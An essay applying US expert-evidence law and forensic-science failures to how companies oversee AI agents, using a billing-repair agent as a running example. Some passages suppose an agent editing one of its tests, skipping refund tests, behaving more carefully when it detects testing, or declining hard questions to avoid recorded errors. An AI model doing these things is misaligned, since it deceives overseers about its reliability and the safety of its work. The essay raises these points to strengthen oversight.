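*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) weakened the distinction between an expert's methods and conclusions. Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he repaired. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive injected doses. Joiner was an adult with a much smaller exposure and a different type of cancer. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and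 the opinion proffered". It also held that appeal courts should reverse such rulings only for abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite rulings on the same method and both rulings can be upheld.

The current text of Rule 702, in force since December 2023, requires the proponent to show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder
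- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case

### A sound method, used badly

A method can work in general and still fail in a particular case. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a minivan tyre that blew out, killing a passenger. Dennis Carlson, a tyre analyst, testified that a defect was to blame. He looked for four physical signs that the owner had driven on an underinflated or overloaded tyre. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tyre was defective.

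This tyre was about five years old and bald in places, with two badly repaired punctures. Carlson conceded that it showed some of each sign, but he dismissed them as too slight to count. He could not say whether it had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The Supreme Court accepted that experts can learn a lot by looking at a tyre, but it held that the trial judge was entitled to decide that Carlson could not reliably tell in this way why this particular tyre had failed. The Court also confirmed that gatekeeping covers engineers and other technical experts as well as scientists.

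In 2016 a panel of presidential science advisers named these two requirements foundational validity and validity as applied. An overseer needs different evidence for each. Trials on many problems with known answers can establish that an agent usually finds the cause of billing faults. They can't establish that it followed its usual procedure on a particular fault, so the overseer also needs the log of that job. Even a log that shows the agent followed every step doesn't establish that the procedure finds the right cause.

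### The *Daubert* factors for an AI

AI is unusually well suited to testing. A company can plant a known fault in a working billing program and ask the agent what went wrong, then repeat the test hundreds of times, which few human experts would tolerate. But such trials test the whole system rather than a theory. Carlson could state his rule about the four signs, so lawyers could attack the rule itself. A language model has no such written rule, and if it writes one down, it may not have used that rule to reach its answer.

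A good score can also mislead. The model may have seen the problems during training, or it may detect that it is being tested and work more carefully than usual. Testing the model on new faults in private code guards against memorised answers. Mixing the trials in with ordinary work helps disguise them, though a capable model may still detect them.

Peer review gives other specialists a chance to find mistakes. The *Daubert* Court did not treat publication as essential, partly because some sound work is too new or too narrow to interest a journal. For an AI, the nearest counterpart to peer review is having an outside team rerun the developer's tests and see every result, including failed runs. A developer's own published report is weaker evidence, because the developer chose which tests to include. A journal's review may also come too late, after the developer has replaced the model.

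The factor about standards applies best to AI. The standards would specify the model version, its instructions, its tools, its computing budget and when it must stop and ask. An error rate applies only to that whole setup, so an agent that did well with a test server may do badly without one. A laboratory can write down one procedure and follow another. With an agent, software can enforce most of the procedure and record any departures, but even strict standards don't make a bad method good.

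General acceptance is the least useful of the five. The *Kumho* Court pointed out that acceptance within a field proves nothing if the field itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example. With AI, it isn't clear whose acceptance should count. Developers have products to sell, and customers may choose a model because it is cheap. Use by a thousand companies is very weak evidence that a model works if none of them measures its mistakes. Wide use would be better evidence if the users recorded failures and shared them.

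The Ninth Circuit also asks whether an expert did the research only in order to testify. A similar question applies to AI testing, because a developer that wants to release a model next week has a reason to stop testing once the figures look good. An overseer should prefer trials in which the test problems and pass mark were chosen before anyone saw any results.

### No errors in 60 tests

Error rates need more care than the other factors, because a short run of successes looks better than it is. Suppose the company plants 60 billing faults and the agent finds the right cause every time. Its observed error rate is zero, but its true rate, over all the faults of this kind that it might meet, could be higher. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 60 correct answers is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p that makes this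 chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A perfect score on 60 tests still allows a true error rate as high as about 5 per cent. An agent that gets one fault in twenty wrong would pass all 60 about once in 22 attempts. The probability that the true rate is below 5 per cent isn't necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the overseer believed before the tests.

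If n tests produce no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299 tests without an error, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes nearly 3,000. A single error in the 60 tests raises the bound from 4.9 to 7.7 per cent.

The formula assumes independent tests. If the 60 faults came from 12 programs, five in each, and the agent always got all five in a program right or all five wrong, the company would effectively have run only 12 tests, and the bound would be 22 per cent. If the company asked the agent about the same fault 60 times, it would learn how consistent the agent is on that fault and almost nothing about others.

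A developer can also get a perfect score by testing enough versions of an agent and reporting only the best result. If it tests ten versions, each with a true error rate of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one passes all 60 tests is about 38 per cent. The published score would be accurate, but the overseer would need to know about the other nine versions to interpret it.

The bound also covers only cases like those in the test. If a fifth of the company's real faults involve refunds and none of the 60 did, the agent could be wrong about every refund fault without the test showing it. Its overall error rate could then be as high as 0.8 × 4.9 + 0.2 × 100, or about 24 per cent. Joiner's experts had the same problem, because their mice were too unlike the man whose illness they wanted to explain.

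### Testing "safe to deploy"

"The fix is safe to deploy" is a verdict, and a company can test how often the agent's verdicts are right. Suppose it collects 100 old repairs, 80 that worked and 20 that later produced wrong bills, and shows the agent each one as it stood before release. The agent calls 60 safe, and all 60 had worked. The upper bound on the error rate of its "safe" verdicts is then just under 5 per cent, which is about as low as an overseer needs if a bad release would do nineteen times as much harm as a delay.

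But this bound holds only if four in five of the repairs the agent judges are good, as they were in the trial. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on that proportion. The agent called 75 per cent of the good repairs safe. It called none of the 20 bad ones safe, but with so small a sample, the true rate at which it calls bad repairs safe could be as high as 14 per cent. The ratio could therefore be as low as 0.75 ÷ 0.14, or about 5.4.

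If the odds that a repair is good start at 4 to 1, a "safe" verdict with that ratio raises the probability to about 96 per cent. The company would learn more by adding bad repairs to the trial than by adding good ones.

The trial also differs from the real job in that the old repairs were other people's work, whereas in the rounding report the agent is judging its own. It may be more lenient with its own work, or miss a fault for the same reason it created it. The trial should therefore include repairs that the agent made.

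Even an excellent record would not settle whether this fix is safe. According to the completed form, the agent edited one of the 212 tests, and the run skipped six tests that cover refunds. If neither happened in the trial, the agent did not use the method whose error rate the company measured. The log is the overseer's only way to find out whether it used that method.

The comparison of last month's 52,000 undisputed bills is better evidence about this fix than the agent's general record. If next month's bills were independent draws from the same mix, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3 ÷ 52,000, or about three wrong bills in a month of that size, which many companies would accept. But bills aren't independent. A fault in the annual tariff would affect every customer on it, and if none of them received a bill last month, the comparison could not have revealed the fault.

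The agent could put all this in place of its original sentence:

> None of last month's 52,000 undisputed bills changed by more than a cent. They included no refunds or annual invoices. In a trial on 20 bad repairs by other people, I called none of the repairs safe. Nobody has tested my verdicts on my own repairs.

### AI evidence without an expert

Rule 702 applies to a human expert who relies on an AI tool, so she has to show that the tool is reliable. It is less clear what happens if nobody calls an expert. Furman gives the example of facial-recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

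The federal committee on evidence rules drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, released for public comment in August 2025, covered "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. If no expert witness presented such evidence, it would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". The committee preferred a separate rule because it had just amended Rule 702 in 2023 and thought a passage on machines would be too specific for a rule about experts in general.

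The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to a timeline in Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. But some members said they did not necessarily support the text and mainly wanted to hear what others thought, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

Furman reports that the committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

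Many opponents of Rule 707 thought it premature. One submission in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) reported that a search of case law up to January 2026 found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The Justice Department told the committee that it would prefer no rule, since judges can already demand an expert when they need one. The American Civil Liberties Union, the New York City Bar Association and federal public defenders countered that the problem is already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

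A search of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. Evidence that nobody challenges may never appear in a written ruling, and a lawyer is unlikely to challenge AI output that he doesn't recognise as AI output.

Other critics objected that "machine-generated" could cover faxes and emails, and that nobody could say exactly what makes a scientific instrument simple. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, supported the rule's goals but argued that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The worry is that lawyers may see a rule for admitting AI output without an expert as a way to save the cost of one. Some commenters also wanted AI to have its own requirements, separate from Rule 702. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, advised against that because the standard for the same AI output would then depend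 on whether it was offered with an expert.

At the committee's May 2026 meeting, a public defender separated copying data from making inferences about it, a distinction that would also help with AI reports. Police use Cellebrite software to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert to vouch for it, but if an AI tool then infers from the messages who the key contacts are, it is doing an analyst's job, and its output should be tested as an analyst's work would be. Roth, who has advised on the draft from the start, made the same distinction. She added that under the present rules a judge could admit such an inference through an ordinary witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702.

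### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three new versions in May. One required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial who could be cross-examined. Members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires an expert but allows exceptions. This redraft states the four requirements in full, where the original only referred to Rule 702. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side and does not apply to facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

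It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which a 2020 statute defines as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Read literally, this definition covers a thermostat, so it does little to settle what counts as AI. The rule would seldom apply to a thermostat, though, because a thermostat reading would rarely count as expert testimony.

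The draft note that accompanies the rule is more useful to an overseer than the rule itself. It suggests that judges consider:

- whether the system's inputs are good enough, and whether its training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output
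- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose

A company could answer the questions about validation and records for its own billing agent within a few weeks. It would struggle with the question about training data, because developers of large models disclose little about it. The term "population" is also much harder to apply to a billing fault than to a facial-recognition system, which may work worse on some groups of people than on others.

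The note advises judges that if nobody can explain an AI system, they should in most cases find its method unproven. The proponent can overcome this presumption by having an expert describe the training and by showing a low error rate in validation studies. The note attributes the difficulty to machines that have "developed the ability to program itself", which is misleading. People choose how to train a language model, but training produces billions of numerical settings that nobody can fully interpret. The method of almost every leading model would therefore be presumed unproven at first.

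Validation should count for more than it does in the note. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court considered whether police could search a truck because a trained dog had signalled that it smelled drugs. Nobody could explain how the dog told one smell from another. The Court held that good performance in controlled trials can be enough reason to trust a dog, and that records from the street may be worse evidence. If the police find nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were no longer there, and if the dog misses drugs, usually nobody finds out. (The police needed less certainty for a search than they would for a conviction.) An overseer of AI should similarly give more weight to trials with known answers than to a plausible explanation, and should be wary of a record made up of jobs nobody complained about.

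In May the committee also discussed a companion draft on deepfakes, the convincing fake recordings or documents that AI can now produce. A party that alleges a fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the item is fake. The other side would then have to show that it is more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than courts ordinarily apply. This way, parties would not have to prove every video authentic. But the Justice Department's representative asked how anybody could produce that initial evidence if the fakes are undetectable. An overseer who investigates an agent's logs only when something looks wrong has the same problem, and can reduce it by also checking some logs at random.

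Both drafts are still a long way from becoming law. The next round of public comment opened in August 2026, and the *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), from the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, listed changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but neither of the AI drafts. The evidence committee had postponed them to its 15 October meeting so that technical experts and practising lawyers could comment first. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, one question for that meeting was whether either rule is necessary.

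Bellin's abstract on Legal Theory Blog, which proposes extending the hearsay rule instead, says the federal proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the 2025 text, but the committee kept the redraft for further study. The redraft's prospects don't look good. There are signs that officials may shelve the project, and Law360 lists concerns about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rule-making compared with the technology, and the definition of AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The parent committee, which must approve a draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

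### Access to the process

Rule 707 would still rely mostly on a human expert to vouch for the machine. In *Beyond the Witness* (2019), the law professors Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn argue that evidence law focuses too much on witnesses. Much modern evidence, such as business records and machine output, comes from a standard process in which no individual has much discretion. Its reliability depends on that process, so questioning one participant may achieve very little. A clerk who printed a wrong invoice, for example, probably doesn't know why the amount was wrong. Cheng and Nunn would instead let the opposing party access the process and look for faults itself.

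In *State v. Chun* (2008), a New Jersey case, experts for both sides examined the source code of the Alcotest, a machine that measures drivers' blood alcohol. They found a programming error that could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. Two samples were usually enough, so someone who tested the machine only in ordinary use, without access to its code, would probably have missed the error. The state's supreme court accepted the machine as generally reliable but required a correction for the error.

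Cheng and Nunn's argument applies only partly to an AI agent. A company can rerun the agent as it would a machine, but the agent doesn't follow one fixed routine. It may search the code first on one job and the tests first on the next, and its choices matter as much as an expert's do. The overseer therefore needs both the full record of the particular job and access to the system to learn how well it performs in general.

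Reading the source code would help less than it did with the Alcotest, because a language model's behaviour depends mainly on the numerical settings that training produced. The most useful access is probably being able to run the exact version that did the work, with the same instructions and tools, on problems the overseer chooses. A company could then plant its own refund faults and find out within days whether the agent can handle them. If the developer has withdrawn the version or changed it without notice, the company can test only a successor, which may make different mistakes.

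A party to a lawsuit can ask the judge to order such access, though developers often object that it would expose trade secrets. The draft note to Rule 707 would also have judges consider whether independent evaluators can obtain "meaningfully available research licenses". The word "meaningfully" matters because a licence that costs more than a university can pay, or forbids researchers to publish their findings, would leave the developer's own figures unchallenged.

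A company that supervises an agent usually has no judge to order access, so it has to negotiate access before it buys. It could ask the developer to keep each version available for a year after use, preserve complete logs, and allow outsiders to test the system and publish the results. A small customer may have too little bargaining power to get all of this. Several customers could jointly pay an independent evaluator and share the cost of running thousands of tests. Each would still need some trials on its own billing system, since an agent that handles every fault in the evaluator's tests may fail on faults in that system.

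## Where have the courts' tests let bad evidence in or kept good evidence out?

Rule 702 is supposed to keep a method out of federal court until someone has shown that it works, and most states have a similar rule. Yet for decades judges let examiners tell juries that a bite mark or a hair came from the defendant, even though nobody knew how often such examiners were wrong. Judges have also excluded sound evidence, particularly from people who said a drug or chemical had made them ill. An overseer who borrows the courts' tests needs to know why they failed, because some of the causes would also apply to AI.

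### Bite marks

A bite mark examiner compares an injury on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. The method assumes that front teeth differ enough to tell people apart, that skin records the differences accurately, and that examiners can read them. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 sources for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, found that the data support none of these assumptions.

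Nobody has measured how common any particular arrangement of front teeth is. Skin stretches during a bite and swells afterwards, so two bites by the same person on the same victim can look different. In one study NIST describes, practitioners often disagreed about whether an injury was a bite.

Doubts about bite-mark identifications predate their use in American courts, which began to admit them in the 1970s. Sauerwein and colleagues mention a British dentist who asked people to bite into food in 1960 and concluded that courts should never admit identifications from tooth marks in bruised flesh.

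Jimmie Duncan spent 27 years on Louisiana's death row. His conviction depended on bite mark and pathology testimony that experts now reject, according to *Jimmie 'Chris' Duncan Is Released After 27 Years on Louisiana’s Death Row* by the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. The group's *2025 in Review* reports that a judge found him factually innocent in May 2025. He left prison on bail that November.

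### Hairs under a microscope

Before the FBI began routine DNA testing of hair, around 2000, its examiners compared hairs under a microscope. This can show that a hair probably didn't come from a suspect, but it can't single out one person. In 2015 the FBI, the Justice Department and two defence groups announced the first results of a review of old testimony. Examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of 268 trials where their evidence helped the prosecution, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015). At least 35 of the defendants in those trials had been sentenced to death, including 33 whose cases contained errors. States had already executed nine of them.

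Some examiners claimed or implied that a hair could only have come from the defendant, and others gave odds for which they had no data (Wisconsin Watch, 2017). At Santae Tribble's trial in Washington, the prosecutor suggested that there was perhaps one chance in ten million that a hair belonged to someone else. DNA tests later showed that one of the 13 hairs in the case came from a dog and that none came from Tribble.

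The 96 per cent figure counts trials in which someone overstated the evidence. It is not the examiners' error rate, though people sometimes quote it as one, and many of those defendants may have been guilty. In a 2002 study, FBI scientists ran DNA tests on 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had judged similar and found that nine pairs, or 11 per cent, came from different people. This is better evidence about the matches themselves, though the figure still depends on how often the police had the right suspect. A juror who heard it would have given the evidence some weight without treating it as proof.

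The FBI's laboratory had no written standards for such testimony until 2012, according to *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit* (2015). The laboratory had also trained several hundred state and local examiners, and the Innocence Project says the courses included some of the same flawed language. The review did not cover those examiners' cases.

### Burned floors and shaken babies

In December 1991 a house fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed Cameron Todd Willingham's three young daughters. Fire investigators told the jury that burn patterns on the floor came from a liquid accelerant and that a web of fine cracks in the window glass meant the fire had burned unusually hot. A jail informant said that Willingham had confessed, but the informant later took this back. Texas executed Willingham in 2004.

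Later experiments showed that glass cracks this way when it cools suddenly, such as when firefighters spray a hot window. The burn patterns can also come from flashover, when a room gets so hot that everything flammable in it ignites almost at once. This can leave marks on the floor that look like those from poured petrol. In 1991 two investigators had burned a house in Florida to test the arson case against Gerald Lewis. They used no accelerant and got the same patterns, and the prosecutor dropped the charges. Craig Beyler, a fire scientist hired by Texas's forensic science commission to review the Willingham case, reported in 2009 that the investigators had no scientific basis for calling the fire arson.

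Experience had done very little to protect fire investigators from error. In a 2005 exercise, 53 of them inspected two rooms that had burned for about two minutes after flashover and tried to identify the quarter of each room where the fire had started. Three were right about the first room, and three were right about the second. Random guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers for each room. Investigators on real cases almost never learn where a fire truly started, so years of practice may make them more confident but no more accurate.

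Shaken baby syndrome is more contested. Doctors diagnose it by inferring violent shaking from signs inside a child's head, typically bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the eyes and a swollen brain. Medical bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics still accept that shaking can cause such injuries. In court, the two sides mainly dispute whether the signs prove shaking, since illnesses and accidental falls can also cause them.

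A Texas jury convicted Robert Roberson in 2003 of murdering his two-year-old daughter, Nikki. His lawyers say she died of pneumonia and the wrong medicines. A 2013 Texas law lets prisoners return to court when the science behind their conviction has changed, but by October 2025 no death row prisoner had won a new trial under it, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). JURIST's *Texas court halts execution of man convicted in shaken baby syndrome case* reports that the state's highest criminal court stayed Roberson's execution under that law in 2016, but a trial court then refused relief and the higher court upheld the refusal in 2023.

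The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals stopped Robert Roberson's execution again in October 2025, a week before the scheduled date, by five votes to four. Its narrow order, *Ex parte Robert Leslie Roberson, III* (2025), dismisses his two newest applications and sends back one question, whether the court's 2024 ruling for another man, Andrew Roark, entitles Roberson to relief. The court had found in Roark's case that the science had evolved and that a jury would probably not have convicted him, according to KVIA's *Texas court halts execution of death row inmate Robert Roberson* (2025).

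On 4 December 2026 Roberson was still on death row. KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing* reports that his lawyers were asking the trial court to schedule a hearing on the evidence. They had also told the court that a Texas prosecution over the same diagnosis had been dismissed that September, and that Danyel Smith, a Georgia prisoner, had won a new trial in July.

### What the national reviews found

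In 2009 a National Academy of Sciences committee published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a report Congress had requested. The committee concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method that had been rigorously shown to link a trace to a particular person or source consistently and with high certainty. It also asked Congress to create an independent agency for forensic science, but Congress never created one.

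In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied, went further and looked for *black-box studies*. In these studies, researchers give examiners samples with known answers and count the mistakes without asking how the examiners reason. DNA analysis met the council's standard for samples from one person or a simple mixture of two. Fingerprint comparison also met it, although the false-match rate could be as high as one in 306 comparisons in one of the two best studies and one in 18 in the other. Firearms comparison did not meet it because there was only one suitable study.

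Bite-mark analysis did worst. PCAST described a test in which 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and answered three questions about each, such as whether it was a human bite. At least 90% of the examiners agreed on all three questions for only eight injuries. Loretta Lynch, then Attorney General, said the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility.

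False or misleading forensic evidence contributed to 39 of the 97 exonerations recorded for 2025, or 40 per cent. These figures come from the National Registry of Exonerations' report on that year, which Levy's *April 14* (2026) reprints in part. For 2024 the registry now counts 44 of 158, or 28 per cent. The share rose even though the number of such cases fell, because other exonerations fell by more. The 2025 total will grow, as the 2024 total did after the registry's *2024 Annual Report* first counted 147 exonerations, 42 of them involving such evidence.

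One of the 39 is Subramanyam Vedam, who spent more than 40 years in prison in Pennsylvania, partly because a forensic witness for the state made mistakes about bullet wounds. Exonerations show that forensic evidence continued to mislead juries after courts adopted stricter tests for experts. We can't use exonerations to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many innocent people remain in prison.

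### When "inconclusive" counts as correct

A firearms examiner compares the marks on two bullets or cartridge cases and decides whether one gun fired both. He can answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive". His error rate depends surprisingly heavily on how one scores the "inconclusive" answers.

PCAST found only one suitable study, which came from the Ames Laboratory in Iowa in 2014. In it, 218 examiners compared cartridge cases from known guns. In the 2,178 comparisons of cases from different guns, the examiners correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared a match in 22, and called 735 inconclusive.

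| How the 735 inconclusive answers count | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 22 ÷ (22 + 1,421) | 1.5% |
| As correct | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| As wrong | (22 + 735) ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST used the first method, which gives one error in 66. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake if the marks on the cartridge cases were clear enough to decide. They also pointed out that an examiner who knows he is being tested can avoid errors by declining to answer hard questions that he might answer in a real case. But some laboratories forbid their staff to eliminate a gun on scratch marks alone, so some of the 735 inconclusive answers only reflect those laboratories' rules. The study can't show how many of the answers were careless or evasive.

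We can learn more from the data by treating "inconclusive" as a result with its own likelihood ratio. In the 1,090 comparisons where one gun had fired both cartridge cases, the examiners answered "inconclusive" 11 times, or 1 per cent of the time. When the cases came from different guns, they did so 34 per cent of the time. An inconclusive answer was therefore about 33 times as likely in this study if the guns were different. A jury that hears "inconclusive" will probably take it as neutral, although it may be quite strong evidence for the defendant.

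In 2023 Maryland's highest court discussed these scoring problems at length in *Abruquah v. State*. It ruled four to three that an examiner should not have given unqualified testimony that bullets came from the defendant's gun.

AI evaluations have the same loophole. Suppose an agent faces 60 planted billing faults, finds the cause of 20, and reports that it couldn't determine the cause of the other 40. It has made no errors, but with only 20 answers, the upper bound on its error rate when it does answer is 14 per cent. Even that bound may be too low if the agent gives up less readily on real jobs, where a customer is waiting for an answer. The overseer should ask for the number of right, wrong and undecided answers for each type of problem.

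### Old rulings that nobody rechecks

Judges often admit a method because other judges have. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeal court allowed three dentists to match a suspect's teeth to a wound on a murdered woman's nose. The court accepted that there was no established science of identifying people from bites, but it allowed the evidence because the wound was unusually deep and clear and the jurors could compare the models and photographs themselves. Courts in other states then cited *Marx* when they admitted much fainter bite marks, and later courts cited those courts. Together the rulings came to look like general acceptance of the method, although they all led back to *Marx*, which was weak support for matching fainter marks.

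Precedent is useful in law because people need to know the rules in advance and similar cases should end in similar ways. Neither reason applies when the question is whether a method works. Judges also take a risk when they depart from a hundred earlier rulings that they don't take when they follow them.

A company could easily make this mistake with AI by approving an agent once and then accepting every successor without review. An approval should name the version and the type of job, and lapse when either changes. The overseer should also keep a list of the decisions that relied on each check. Then, if a check turns out to be worthless, someone can redo those decisions in days, while Roberson has waited years for a court to reconsider one.

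### What judges know about error rates

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges on whether they understood the *Daubert* factors. About nine in ten thought gatekeeping was a proper job for a judge, but only about one in twenty could clearly explain either falsifiability (whether some possible observation would show a theory to be wrong) or error rates. Most did understand peer review and general acceptance, which they could assess by asking what other specialists thought.

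The survey may be a little unfair, because explaining a term over the telephone is harder than using the idea, but experiments are not much more encouraging. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a description of an expert's research, which was either sound or had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws did not significantly affect whether the judges would admit the evidence. In 2019 Jacqueline Chorn and Kovera varied the reliability and validity of a psychological test on which an expert relied, and found that this did not influence judges, lawyers or mock jurors.

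People who oversee AI will often be no better at statistics than judges are. A company can reduce this problem by having a specialist set numerical requirements once, such as "at least 300 independent tests and no errors", which an ordinary reviewer can apply without understanding where the 300 came from. The company should also slip a few reports with known flaws into the review queue to learn whether its reviewers notice the flaws.

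### Who pays for the other expert?

The evidence rules rely on the opposing party to attack weak evidence, which a poor defendant often can't afford to do. Prosecutors charged Anthony Ray Hinton with two murders in Alabama in 1985, and their case depended on experts who said that six bullets came from his mother's revolver. His lawyer believed that the state would pay only $1,000 for a defence expert, not knowing that it had removed that limit. The only expert he could find at that price was a civil engineer who had trouble using the microscope, and the prosecutor got the engineer to admit to the jury that he had only one eye. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that the lawyer's mistake fell below the standard the Constitution requires. Alabama released Hinton in 2015, after nearly 30 years, when its own experts could not match the bullets to the gun.

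Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld (2009) read the transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts had testified against people whom DNA later cleared. In 82 of the trials, or 60 per cent, an analyst for the prosecution misstated the data or made claims that no data supported. Defence lawyers seldom questioned the analysts about these statements or had an expert of their own.

An ordinary AI report has no opposing party to challenge it, so this failure is the default. The fix is cheap, since having a second system challenge the report may cost a few dollars. A model from another developer is less likely to miss the same errors as the first. Someone other than the manager who wants the release should control the budget for these challenges.

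### Stricter with money than with prison

Michael Risinger (2000) reviewed the reported decisions after *Daubert* and found that companies usually won when they challenged the experts of people suing them, while criminal defendants almost always lost when they challenged the government's experts. This suggests that courts examined expert evidence less carefully when a defendant could go to prison, which is where one would expect the most care. The National Academy's committee described the same pattern nine years later.

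Reported decisions aren't a fair sample, because strong challenges may lead to a settlement or plea bargain before a judge writes an opinion. Some of the government's experts also have better methods. But courts admitted hair and bite mark testimony throughout this period, so that can't be the whole explanation. Companies can pay for lawyers who specialise in such challenges, and elected state judges may hesitate to exclude evidence that would convict an accused murderer.

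AI oversight could develop a similar imbalance, because scrutiny tends to follow complaints. Customers will complain about overcharges but not undercharges, so a company that waits for complaints will test its billing agent mostly on overcharges. Before anyone complains, the company should decide how carefully to check each kind of claim based on the harm a mistake would do.

### "It goes to weight"

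A judge who has doubts about an expert can avoid a ruling by saying the problem affects only the weight of the evidence. Sometimes this is right, for instance when two competent experts disagree about a measurement. But many judges also left Rule 702's requirements, such as sufficient data, to the jury.

Furman describes a confusion that helps explain how this happens. For a few questions about admissibility, the judge doesn't apply the usual more-likely-than-not standard and asks only whether there is enough evidence for a jury to find the fact. Some courts have applied this easier standard to questions that call for the usual one. A judge who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an expert's method is reliable must exclude his opinion under the usual standard, but could well admit it under the easier one.

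Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, read 1,059 federal rulings on experts from 2020 and reported that about two-thirds did not mention the more-likely-than-not standard. The group wanted a stricter rule, and a judge can apply a standard without naming it. Still, the drafting committee came to a similar view of the case law. The 2023 amendment put the standard into the text of Rule 702, and the committee wrote in its note that courts had applied the rule incorrectly when they treated its requirements as questions of weight rather than admissibility.

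The clearest effects so far are in appeals. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, threw out a $20 million award over smart thermostats. An expert had testified that earlier licences showed what other companies agreed to pay per device, but the court found that they didn't. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit said courts should not presume that expert evidence is admissible.

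These are civil cases, and it is hard to tell whether juries now hear better evidence overall. Counting exclusions could mislead, because lawyers who expect a stricter judge may drop their weakest experts before the judge rules.

The same habit appears in AI oversight when a reviewer gives a report one overall score. The rounding agent's clear explanation and 212 passing tests could then make up for the six skipped refund tests. If refunds matter, the company should make those six tests a condition of release, so that good evidence on other points can't substitute for them. Other shortcomings, such as a small sample, can just lower the reviewer's confidence.

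### Does the wording of the test matter?

Lawyers have argued for thirty years about whether *Frye* or *Daubert* is the better test. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon (2005) measured the difference by studying how often companies facing injury claims in state court moved their cases to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. Companies can sometimes do this, and if *Daubert* were stricter, those in a *Frye* state would have a reason to move until their state adopted *Daubert* too. Cheng and Yoon compared New York, which kept *Frye*, with neighbouring Connecticut, which switched to *Daubert* in 1997, and then looked at the rest of the country. They found that switching had no significant effect on how often companies moved their cases.

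This shows only what defence lawyers in civil cases expected from the two tests, so judges' rulings could still differ. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had earlier found that federal judges rejected more of the challenged expert evidence in civil cases in the years after *Daubert*. Both results fit Cheng and Yoon's suggestion that the decision mainly made judges everywhere more alert to bad science, whichever test their state used.

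This is a reason for overseers to spend less time on the wording of a standard for AI claims and more on whether anybody will enforce it. A requirement of "reliable methods" would not have excluded any of the methods above unless somebody had error rates and a reason to check them.

### Good evidence kept out

Strict gatekeeping can also exclude sound evidence. This happens especially in toxic injury cases, where the person who is ill has to prove that a product caused the illness. When *Daubert* went back to the Ninth Circuit, the court said that the families' statistics had to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The arithmetic behind this is simple. The *relative risk* (RR) is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among others, and the share of exposed patients whose illness comes from the exposure is roughly

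(RR − 1) ÷ RR.

With a relative risk of 2, that is one half, which matches the civil standard of proof. Now suppose that 100 in every million people get a certain cancer anyway, and 150 in every million get it if they work with a solvent. The relative risk is 1.5, so the solvent caused a third of the workers' cancers. Each worker has only a one-in-three chance of being one of the victims, so under this rule all of them lose. (The formula can also understate the harm, because it misses people who would have fallen ill later anyway.)

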